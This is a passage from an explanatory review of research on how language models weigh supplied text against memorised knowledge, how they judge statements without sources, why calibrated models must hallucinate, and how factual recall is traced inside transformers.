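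Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a better-balanced test. Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic, half with true conclusions and half with false ones, and they measured the bias separately for valid and invalid arguments. Here is the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, when it answered immediately:

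| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The model scored 39.1 points lower on valid arguments when the conclusion was false, and 30.5 points lower on invalid arguments when the conclusion was true. The bias is the average of these two drops, 34.8 points. A model that gave the same answer to every argument would have a bias of zero, so a tendency to answer "invalid" can't produce the effect by itself.

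Thinking before answering removed most of the bias, which fell from 34.8 points to about 10 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to under 2 in the newer Qwen3-14B. Thinking is probably why the best models in Poddar and colleagues' study show so little bias, although that study did not isolate its effect.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that the bias extends beyond syllogisms about categories to arguments about what people must or may do and about what is certain or possible.

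### Validity and truth inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes. They averaged the activations just before the verdict "valid", averaged those just before "invalid", and subtracted one from the other:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{validity}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{valid}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{invalid}}$$

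The result is a direction from "invalid" towards "valid". The same method produced a second direction when applied to a task in which the models judged single statements true or false.

These directions had a cosine similarity of between about 0.5 and 0.6 in the two main models, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They would have little in common if a model kept the two ideas apart. The validity direction was much less similar to directions from two other yes-or-no tasks, at 0.13 or below.

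Similarity alone does not show that one judgment influences the other, so the researchers added the truth direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model was judging a syllogism. Doing this in some of the later layers flipped many of the verdicts on validity. Adding or subtracting the validity direction also changed verdicts on whether statements were true.

They then tried to separate validity from truth in the model's activations. They took the average activations during the validity task, subtracted the average during the truth task, and added 1.5 times the difference at one layer of Qwen2.5-32B. The bias fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, and overall accuracy stayed at about 82%. This fix requires access to the model's internals, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it.

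Across the ten models tested, thinking before answering removed most of the bias, but the two directions remained about as similar as when the models answered at once. So the overlap may make the bias possible without always causing it. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from the training text, where people who write valid arguments usually start from true premises.

### When the text contradicts what the model learned

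In all of these tests, the text either fails to support something the model treats as true or supports something it treats as false. The conflict is harder when someone asks a factual question and the document's answer differs from the one in the model's weights.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automatically altered documents to conflict with what a model already believed. They tested Google's T5, which they had trained to answer questions from documents, and counted only questions that it had answered correctly from the unaltered text. One document said that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" throughout and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. T5 still answered Germany, although the correct answer according to the altered document was Taiwan.

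T5 repeated the memorised answer up to 20% of the time when trained on questions from Google searches, and up to 75% when trained on questions about news. It often gave an answer that was neither the memorised one nor the one in the text, and that answer was usually wrong. Larger versions of T5 relied more on memory than smaller ones. Training on altered documents almost eliminated the problem, which suggests that the models ignored the text largely because nothing in their training had required them to read it.

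The share of passages containing an answer also affects how often the model gives it. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a model received several passages, some or all of them altered to contain a substitute answer. The model gave that answer about 10% of the time when a quarter of the passages were altered, 28% when half were, and 68% when all were.

Current models tend to do the opposite. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 factual questions. The table shows how often five models repeated the falsehood. For the second column, the model had answered the question once before it saw the false sentence. The last two columns come from a smaller test with 100 questions.

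| Model | Sentence, then question | After answering once | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The instruction mattered far more than anything else. Changing it took GPT-5.5 from always following the same false sentence to almost never following it. The two open models, Llama and DeepSeek, were much worse at setting the document aside. By contrast, GPT-3.5's verdicts hardly changed when McKenna and colleagues told it to ignore what it knew.

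Some of the deference in the first column is less alarming than it looks, because the models had no correct answer to abandon on many questions. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. But both also followed the sentence 99% of the time on the third of the questions about the best-known subjects. For these two models, the subject's fame made a clear difference once they had answered the question themselves. Claude then switched to the sentence's answer on 95% of the questions about the most obscure subjects and 72% of those about the best-known ones. Llama showed much the same difference without having answered first.

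Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that GPT-5.2 followed such instructions less reliably. They used whole passages instead of single sentences, and multiple-choice questions that required an explanation before the answer. When they told the model to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs. When they told it to use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that matched its beliefs and 33.7% with one that plausibly contradicted them. It scored 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible, as in a passage where a dance party caused the grooves on a moon of Mars.

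A well-written passage is evidently harder for a model to ignore than a bare assertion. But the questions in *Task Matters* had more than one defensible answer, and the plausible passages came from existing sources, so when GPT-5.2 adopted a passage's answer, it disobeyed the instruction without necessarily saying anything false.

### Why neither policy is always right

In grounded verification, the model should follow the given text, even if it says that the US fought Taiwan. Someone checking a summary of a novel wants to know whether it matches the novel. If the user wants to know whether a statement is true, the model has to weigh the text against what it learned in training, and either may be wrong. The text may report an election held after the model's training ended, but it may also be out of date, mistaken or written to deceive.

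In *ClashEval* (2024), Claude Opus and GPT-4o both used the document's answer 90% of the time when it was right and their own was wrong. When the document was wrong and the model had been right, Claude Opus followed the document 31% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. Both models were therefore better than chance at telling which source to trust, although GPT-4o gave up its correct answer more often than it kept it.

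On these figures, the best policy depends on how often the documents are right. Suppose that exactly one source is right in each conflict and that the document is right in half of them. Claude Opus, which kept its own correct answer in 58.5% of cases, would then answer correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that always followed the document. If the document is right in 95% of conflicts, Claude Opus would get about 89% and the model that always follows the document 95%. Always following the document works better once the documents are right in more than about 86% of conflicts. A chatbot that answers from a company's own carefully maintained manual should therefore follow the manual, while one that reads arbitrary web pages should sometimes keep its own answer.

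Ideally, models would resist the supplied text only on facts that they know well and that don't change. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Jeripity Venkata found more resistance on well-known facts. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text changes models' answers least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. If so, a model may give the name of the prime minister it learned in training even though the document is likely to be newer. Jeripity Venkata looked for a related effect, using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none. Most of those questions concerned settled facts, such as who directed a film, so the two results don't contradict each other.

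### Has the problem gone in frontier models?

On short, explicit tests, models' tendency to follow their own beliefs over the given text has nearly disappeared. The best models of 2025 made almost no errors on syllogisms, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched between document and memory when told to. It is unclear whether anyone has rerun the random-premise test on the frontier models of 2026, so we have no direct comparison with GPT-3.5's figures of 41.3% and 18.8%. A test similar to the entity-swap test still shows an effect, though a smaller one.

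In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones but kept the relations between them. For example, if 14 casualties consisted of 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up. A model that worked only from the text would do equally well on both versions.

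Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real details and 92.3% with the invented ones, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. All nine models in the study did worse with invented details. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the details, each model's drop was too large to be explained by chance.

More thinking did not close the gap. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable thinking, lost 3.1 points at the low setting and 4.4 at both the medium and high settings. With syllogisms, by contrast, thinking removed most of the bias. A syllogism has only two premises, which a model can write out and check one by one. Each *MemoReason* document contains about 40 names and numbers, which leaves more room for mistakes.

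When the models got a reasoning question about an invented document wrong, they gave the answer from the original Wikipedia article only 1% to 3% of the time, so they weren't simply reciting Wikipedia. T5's mistake of answering "Germany" when given a document about Taiwan has become rare. Familiar names seem to help a model keep track of who did what, and without them it makes more mistakes of every kind. Unfamiliar names may also be harder to process for reasons unrelated to memory, and Tighidet and colleagues don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

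Documents that mixed familiar and unfamiliar details were the hardest. Accuracy fell as the researchers replaced more details with invented ones, was lowest when about half were invented, and then partly recovered. Real contracts and news reports often mix the two in this way, with known companies doing things that the model has never read about. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe related errors, in which the prompt supports one answer but the model gives another that fits a more common association.

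There is also no obvious part of the network to switch off. Researchers have identified some attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, that seemed to make a model rely on either the supplied text or its memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that later work found these heads can switch roles when the conflict between text and memory changes slightly, so altering one doesn't reliably make a model follow the text.

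Tighidet and colleagues tested question answering, and a checker that only has to approve or reject a statement might do better or worse. Anyone who relies on such a checker can test it with the same method. The verdict should flip if they change a fact that the statement depends on in the document alone, and stay the same if they change a name in both the document and the statement.

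## How well do models judge a statement with no text to consult?

Without a supplied text, a model can rely only on what it learned in training, which may not include the relevant fact. When Vazhentsev and colleagues compared methods on nine datasets in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored a true statement above a false one about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small open models did so a little over 70% of the time.

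### Early tests

In 2020, Khabsa and colleagues checked FEVER claims by hiding the last named entity in each one and having BERT fill the gap. An NLI model compared the completed sentence with the original claim, and a small classifier then labelled the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". If BERT completes "Thomas Jefferson founded the University of ..." with "Virginia", for example, that counts in favour of the claim that Jefferson founded the University of Virginia.

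The model classified 49% of the claims correctly, compared with 33% for guessing and up to 77% for systems that searched Wikipedia. It labelled far too many claims "supported". It correctly classified 92% of the supported claims, but only 38% of the refuted ones and 15% of those without enough information.

BERT reached 57% when the researchers trained it directly on labelled claims instead of having it fill in blanks. The improvement may not reflect more knowledge, because training on FEVER's claims also lets a model learn how crowd workers word false statements. Programs managed to answer NLI questions without the premise in the same way.

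Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know About Facts?*, tested larger models on Pinocchio, a set of 20,713 questions they made from claims in existing fact-checking datasets covering Wikipedia, politics, health and science. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not sure enough". The best model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaged 47.0% over four styles of prompt. Always answering "no" would have scored 41%.

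Even with worked examples and reasoning, GPT-3.5 did worse on four of the seven parts of the Pinocchio test than a program that always gave the most common answer. On claims about facts that change over time, it scored 37.4%, although "yes" was correct for 58% of them. Some of this is due to the test's design, because "not sure enough" was the right answer when the original annotators had lacked evidence, and a model without their documents can't know what they had found.

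### Eighteen methods on three small models

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested 18 methods on three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. Their nine datasets include sentences made from templates, claims taken from chatbot answers and claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The table shows five of the results as ROC-AUC multiplied by 100. The first four rows are averages over the three models.

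| Method | All nine datasets | Without PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Asking the model | 72.0 | 72.6 |
| INTRA, based on activations | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Asking the model, with search results | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, without search | 84.0 | 83.9 |

For the "asking" rows, the prompt for each small model included ten worked examples and required a brief explanation before the answer "true" or "false". A one-word answer ranks statements more coarsely than a graded score, so these rows may understate how well the models can distinguish true statements from false ones. The search version added the top five snippets from a Google search to the prompt.

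The researchers' own method, INTRA (Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment), is a probe that combines several layers of the network. Layers are the successive stages of computation that a text passes through.

1. **Read the claim.** The model processes the claim once, as though it had written it in reply to the request "Generate true statement". INTRA records the activations for each token in the middle third of the layers (layers 11 to 22 in Llama).
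2. **Combine the tokens.** At each layer $l$, it takes a weighted average of the tokens' activations, $\mathbf{h}_l=\sum_i \alpha_{l,i}\mathbf{h}_{l,i}$. The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from training, so the method can learn which tokens matter most.
3. **Score each layer.** As in other probes, a simple classifier turns the average into a probability that the claim is true, $p_l$.
4. **Combine the layers.** INTRA first puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale, because 0.8 at one layer may mean something different from 0.8 at another. It then adds them up with learned weights, $\sum_l \beta_l\,q(p_l)+b$, where $q$ is the rescaling.

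Combining layers helped. With Llama, layer 16 alone averaged 74.4, and layers 11 to 22 together averaged 77.7. The earliest layers (0 to 8) reached only 65.3, and the last layers (24 to 32) reached 68.0.

INTRA's lead over simply asking the model depends on one dataset, PopQA, which contains claims about subjects of varying fame. INTRA was trained on part of PopQA, which is also one of the nine test sets. The test claims concern different subjects and use different question templates, but they are the same kind of claim. Without PopQA, asking comes out slightly ahead, as the table's last column shows. INTRA still wins with Llama but loses with the other two models. These results don't establish whether a probe like INTRA detects truth or only something that tends to accompany it.

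INTRA's clearer advantage is speed. On the researchers' hardware, it took about 56 milliseconds per claim, compared with 250 for asking the model and 950 for asking it with search. But like any probe, it requires access to the model's activations.

### Easy datasets and hard ones

Results differ widely across the nine datasets, which an average doesn't show. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on five of them, with GPT-4.1 for comparison.

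| Dataset | Kind of claim | Sentence probability | Asking | INTRA | Asking with search | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland" | 95.8 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| PopQA | Llama's answers to short questions | 78.2 | 72.8 | 89.3 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Wild Hallucinations | Parts of Llama's long answers on obscure subjects | 70.0 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 |
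| AVeriTeC | Real claims checked by people | 67.4 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| X-Fact | Real claims in 25 languages | 53.5 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 73.3 | 62.8 |

Models judge nearly all the statements in Cities correctly, but on X-Fact Llama does little better than guessing unless it can search. Results on real claims will probably be closer to those in the last two rows. Search improved Llama's verdicts on only those two of the nine datasets, though it improved Ministral's on more. Some of Llama's gain may come from search results that include a fact-checker's published verdict on the same claim.

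Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that researchers now design methods to suit the template datasets because they have used them so often. One older probe scored 99.9 with Llama on Cities, the dataset introduced alongside it, but no more than 57.4 on three of the others. A high score on Cities alone is therefore poor evidence that a method will work on other datasets.

Results also depend on how well known the subject is. PopQA records how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page, and the researchers used these counts to divide the claims into five groups. Sentence probability failed on the most obscure subjects and improved as page views rose. Asking the model was most competitive with the other methods on the most obscure subjects, but lost that advantage on better-known ones. INTRA did best in all five groups, though it was trained on PopQA.

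The results by language are weaker evidence. Only five of X-Fact's languages had enough claims to give stable figures, and no method was best in more than two of them. The best score ranged from 59 in Portuguese to 71 in Romanian. The researchers picked the best method for each language after seeing the results, so its lead over the others is probably exaggerated. Outside English, models also sometimes refused or gave no usable verdict when asked, in the worst case on 58% of the claims.

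### Frontier models

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer closed-book results come from a test in which models answered questions instead of judging statements. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (February 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave four models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, such as in which years the Mexican leader Santa Anna was vice president.

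| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Claude scored low partly because it declined to answer a third of the questions. It got about 55% of the rest right, similar to GPT-5 and Grok 4. Newer models have since scored higher than all four.

These figures don't directly measure how accurately models judge statements, because a model may recognise a correct date that it could not have produced. SimpleQA's questions are also obscure, and the same models would do far better on country capitals. Still, about half the answers from three of these models were wrong, so even a frontier model's memory is unreliable on minor details.

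### Why a sentence's probability is a poor measure of its truth

A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which estimates how likely someone is to write exactly those words. That depends on the sentence's topic, length and phrasing as well as its truth, so a high probability does not by itself show that a sentence is true.

A language model can assign a higher probability to a false sentence than to a true one because the false sentence is shorter and uses more common wording. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but it is shorter and more commonly worded than the true sentence "The seat of Australia's national government is the inland municipality of Canberra." Suppose the false sentence has six tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and the true one has twelve, each with a probability of 0.05. The false sentence then has a probability of 0.1⁶, or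 one in a million, and the true one has a probability of 0.05¹², which is about four billion times smaller. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length, but the true sentence still scores lower because its typical token is half as probable.

Khabsa and colleagues ran into this problem when they had BERT fill in blanks in claims. One true FEVER claim is "Tim Roth was born in 1961". With the year hidden, BERT filled in "London", so the method marked the claim wrong. Wikipedia usually gives birth years in brackets after the name and uses "was born in" for places, so BERT chose a place for every test claim of this form. Khabsa and colleagues concluded that to get the year, one would have to write "Tim Roth (born ...".

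Sentence probability works much better when the true and false statements share their wording. In Cities, each pair differs only in the name of the country, so most other influences on probability cancel out, and Llama's sentence probabilities score 95.8. In X-Fact, the claims don't share wording, and the score falls to 53.5.

Claim-conditioned probability is meant to give the same benefit for any sentence. It ignores the probability that the model gave to other ways of saying the same thing and to other topics. In the comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues, it did no better on average than the plain sentence probability. Asking the model whether a statement is true avoids part of the problem, because "true" and "false" are then alternative continuations of the same statement. An odd phrase may still influence the verdict, but its rarity alone no longer lowers the score.

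### How errors in judging lead to errors in writing

Sentence probability is a crude test of truth, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to prove a result about the errors models make when they write. Any language model can serve as a classifier that labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a chosen cutoff, and an error otherwise. They show that if this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors.

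Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible texts that contain an error, with $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of texts in each. The training data contain only valid texts. The classifier's cutoff is $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and its test is an even mix: half the texts are valid ones, sampled as in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Then

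$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test texts that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The correction $\delta$ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff and those texts' share of the training distribution.

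The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The text makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, so the model's probability of generating it is more than twice its share of the test.

If the classifier rejects valid texts, the argument is less direct. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 30% of the training distribution. A calibrated model must then give about 30% of its probability to texts below the cutoff. Little of that can go to valid texts, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so almost all of it must go to errors.

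Birthdays are a convenient example because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. For 1,000 people who are equally likely to come up, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. Suppose a model has learned 700 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 300 people.

- Each of the 700 known birthdays has a probability of 1/1,000, which is well above the cutoff of 1/364,000. The classifier accepts them.
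- Every date for the other 300 people has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cutoff. The classifier rejects them all, including the 300 correct ones.
- The classifier is therefore wrong on 30% of the valid half of the test and on none of the false half, so err_iiv = 0.15.
- The 700 accepted statements have 70% of the model's probability and are 70% of the training distribution, so δ = 0.

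The inequality gives err ≥ 2 × 0.15 − 1,000/364,000 − 0 ≈ 29.7%. The model's real error rate is 0.3 × 364/365 ≈ 29.9%, so the lower bound is almost exact here.

A model that output "I don't know" for those 300 people would make no errors. The inequality allows this because the model would give 30% of its probability to a reply that the training text doesn't contain, which would raise δ to 0.3 and cancel the floor. But training to predict text tends to push δ towards zero, because if the model gave the texts above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions.

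### Facts that appear only once

The birthday example assumed that the model had failed to learn 300 facts. In practice nobody can list what is missing from a model's training data, but a method devised by Alan Turing can be used to estimate how much is missing. It estimates the chance that the next item in a sample will be new as roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once.

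Suppose a training set mentions birthdays ten times. Six mentions are of Einstein's birthday, and the other four come from different people's obituaries. Four of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so there is about a 40% chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to someone whose birthday isn't in the training set. A calibrated model has to spread its probability over that person's possible birthdays, nearly all of which are wrong.

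Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this idea to set a floor on errors. Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). In short, if 20% of the birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

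The guarantee can fall well below 20% when the dataset is small. With a million examples and δ = 0, it is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.118, or just under 8%. With 100 million, it is 18%. The result uses the facts a model saw once to estimate how many others the model never saw. It does not mean that the model will forget the particular facts it saw once.

The floor also can't be raised much. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to $s$, so missing facts alone don't force a much higher rate.

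In simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found that errors rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns then made their models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved the errors in some cases, as one would expect if calibration is part of the cause.

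### Assumptions and objections

The seen-once bound assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contain. Both bounds assume that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that dropping some of these simplifications would lead to more errors, since a model trained on falsehoods will probably repeat some of them.

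A more serious restriction is that the floor assumes a calibrated model. It applies to a model after its first stage of training, when it only predicts text. Developers then train chatbots further, which can break the calibration. The paper also argues that such errors are avoidable, since a program with a database of answers could say "I don't know" to every other question. It attributes their persistence to tests that give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".

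The main inequality also guarantees nothing about true-or-false questions. Each has only one wrong answer, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is 1 and cancels the rest. Kalai and colleagues give a separate bound for questions with exactly one right answer among $C$ choices:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{C}\right)\cdot\text{opt}$$

where opt is the lowest error rate that any classifier of this kind could achieve with the same model design. With two choices this becomes err ≥ opt. But a large enough network could in principle memorise every answer, which would make opt zero. So the floor has force for a model that writes out a birthday, and much less for one that only has to approve or reject a date.

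Missing facts don't explain every kind of error either. Chatbots are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, yet real publications are usually mentioned in many places, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 paper and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to a different assumption in the 2023 proof, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In science, known facts make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. If all were equally likely, a model could almost never say anything both new and correct.

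Models trained to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA with given effects, made more discoveries when their training sets contained more one-off facts. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's training data ended. Going beyond the training data therefore produces both errors and discoveries. If half of the plausible new statements are true, a model will produce, on average, one discovery for every falsehood.

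Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that a model with limited memory would make errors even if it had seen every fact, trained perfectly and was allowed to reject anything else. The model's task is the simplest form of closed-book verification, which is to decide whether a given statement is one of the stored facts.

Suppose such a checker accepts every true statement and a share $\varepsilon$ of the false ones. When false statements vastly outnumber true ones, it needs at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of memory per fact. Accepting 1% of false statements takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and each halving of that rate takes one more. With 364 wrong dates per person, a 1% rate means accepting three or four false birthdays for each person whose birthday the checker has stored. Without more memory, it can accept fewer false statements only by rejecting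 some true ones.

Guo and Li also work out what errors look like when a model must give a probability and training penalises confident mistakes. If the model is short of memory, the best use of that memory is to give every true fact high confidence, most false statements none, and a few false statements exactly the same confidence as the facts, rather than to be unsure about everything. The researchers found this tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in larger models trained further on book numbers (ISBNs).

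The theory covers only facts that follow no pattern. Current models have billions of weights, but Guo and Li argue that little of this capacity goes to any one set of arbitrary facts, because training gives priority to grammar and reasoning, which improve a model's predictions more.

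## How are facts stored in a model, and why can it fail to reach them?

A model may get a fact wrong because the fact isn't in its weights (a failure of encoding), or because it is there but the model can't produce it when asked (a failure of recall). Kalai and colleagues' error bounds concern facts missing from the training data. For facts in Wikipedia, the best models now seem to fail more often at recall than at encoding. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimated that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 such facts, but couldn't reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of them without thinking.

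### One fact's path through a network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for every token and updates each list at every layer by adding two contributions:

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{h}_i^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{a}_i^{(l)} + \mathbf{m}_i^{(l)}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $\mathbf{a}$ comes from attention, which copies information from earlier tokens. The term $\mathbf{m}$ comes from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. To continue "Beats Music is owned by", the model uses the list at the last token, "by". Any information about Beats Music in that list has to come through attention, because nothing else moves information between tokens.

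According to Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, this usually happens in three steps.

1. **Enrich the subject.** In the earlier layers, MLPs add information about Beats Music to the list at the last token of its name. Much of it has nothing to do with the question.
2. **Read the relation.** Attention carries "is owned by" to the last token of the sentence.
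3. **Extract the attribute.** In later layers, attention heads at the last token use the relation to pick out "Apple" from the information at the subject.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already found evidence for the first step with a method called causal tracing. They ran a model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". In the first run they recorded all the activations. In the second they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable. In the third they added the same noise but restored the original activations at one token and one layer. The effect of that one restoration is

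$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of that effect came from the MLPs. Few people expected such a large effect from a point in the middle of the sentence. Restoring activations just before the answer also helped, which is less surprising. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extended the method to models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, and found the same two sites in all four models it traced.

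Geva and colleagues tested the other steps on GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last token to the subject over a few adjacent layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence cut it by 35% to 45%. That drop came at earlier layers, which is why they put reading the relation before extracting the attribute.

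To see what information had accumulated at the subject, the researchers converted its activations into words using the operation that produces the model's final prediction. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

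The right answer was rarely at the top of this list. When attention extracted it, its average rank at the subject had been only about 1,000th, so attention was selecting the answer and not just copying the strongest word. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in 68% of GPT-2's sentences, so the account describes what usually happens. It comes from small, old models, and only from sentences they got right. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) complicated the account by finding several separate mechanisms that add up to the right answer, although none is enough alone. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a version of the account as the canonical picture.

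The account also suggests one way a model can fail to reach a stored fact. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) studied models built by connecting an image reader to an existing language model. The original language models used their early MLPs to recall facts about a named subject, but the combined models, which had to recognise the subject in an image, did not. By the time a combined model has identified the subject, it has probably passed the layers that would have supplied the facts.

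### Does tracing show where a fact is?

Meng and colleagues went further and proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store the facts. They tested this by changing the weights of a single MLP so that a model would place the Space Needle in Paris. The edits usually worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the edits did not work best at the layers that tracing identified. Across 652 facts that GPT-J could complete, the correlation between a layer's tracing result and the success of an edit there was close to zero at most layers, and slightly negative at layer 6, the one usually edited. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits to the early and middle layers succeeded even for facts that tracing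 had placed elsewhere.

Tracing can also locate the same fact at different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for inspecting models, placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording.

Causal tracing restores activations, not weights, which helps explain these results. It shows that information needed for the answer passes through a certain point, but weights in several earlier layers may have produced that information.

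Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that a subject's activations must pass through for the model to recall a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they skipped as many layers as possible, filled the gaps with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still answered "German". In their illustration, layers 4 and 8 were enough. Most facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B required several layers, often with gaps between them. Most could also be retrieved through at least one other set of layers, usually deeper and longer. An edit to a layer may therefore succeed because it changes a necessary step in the computation, whether or not the fact is stored in that layer.

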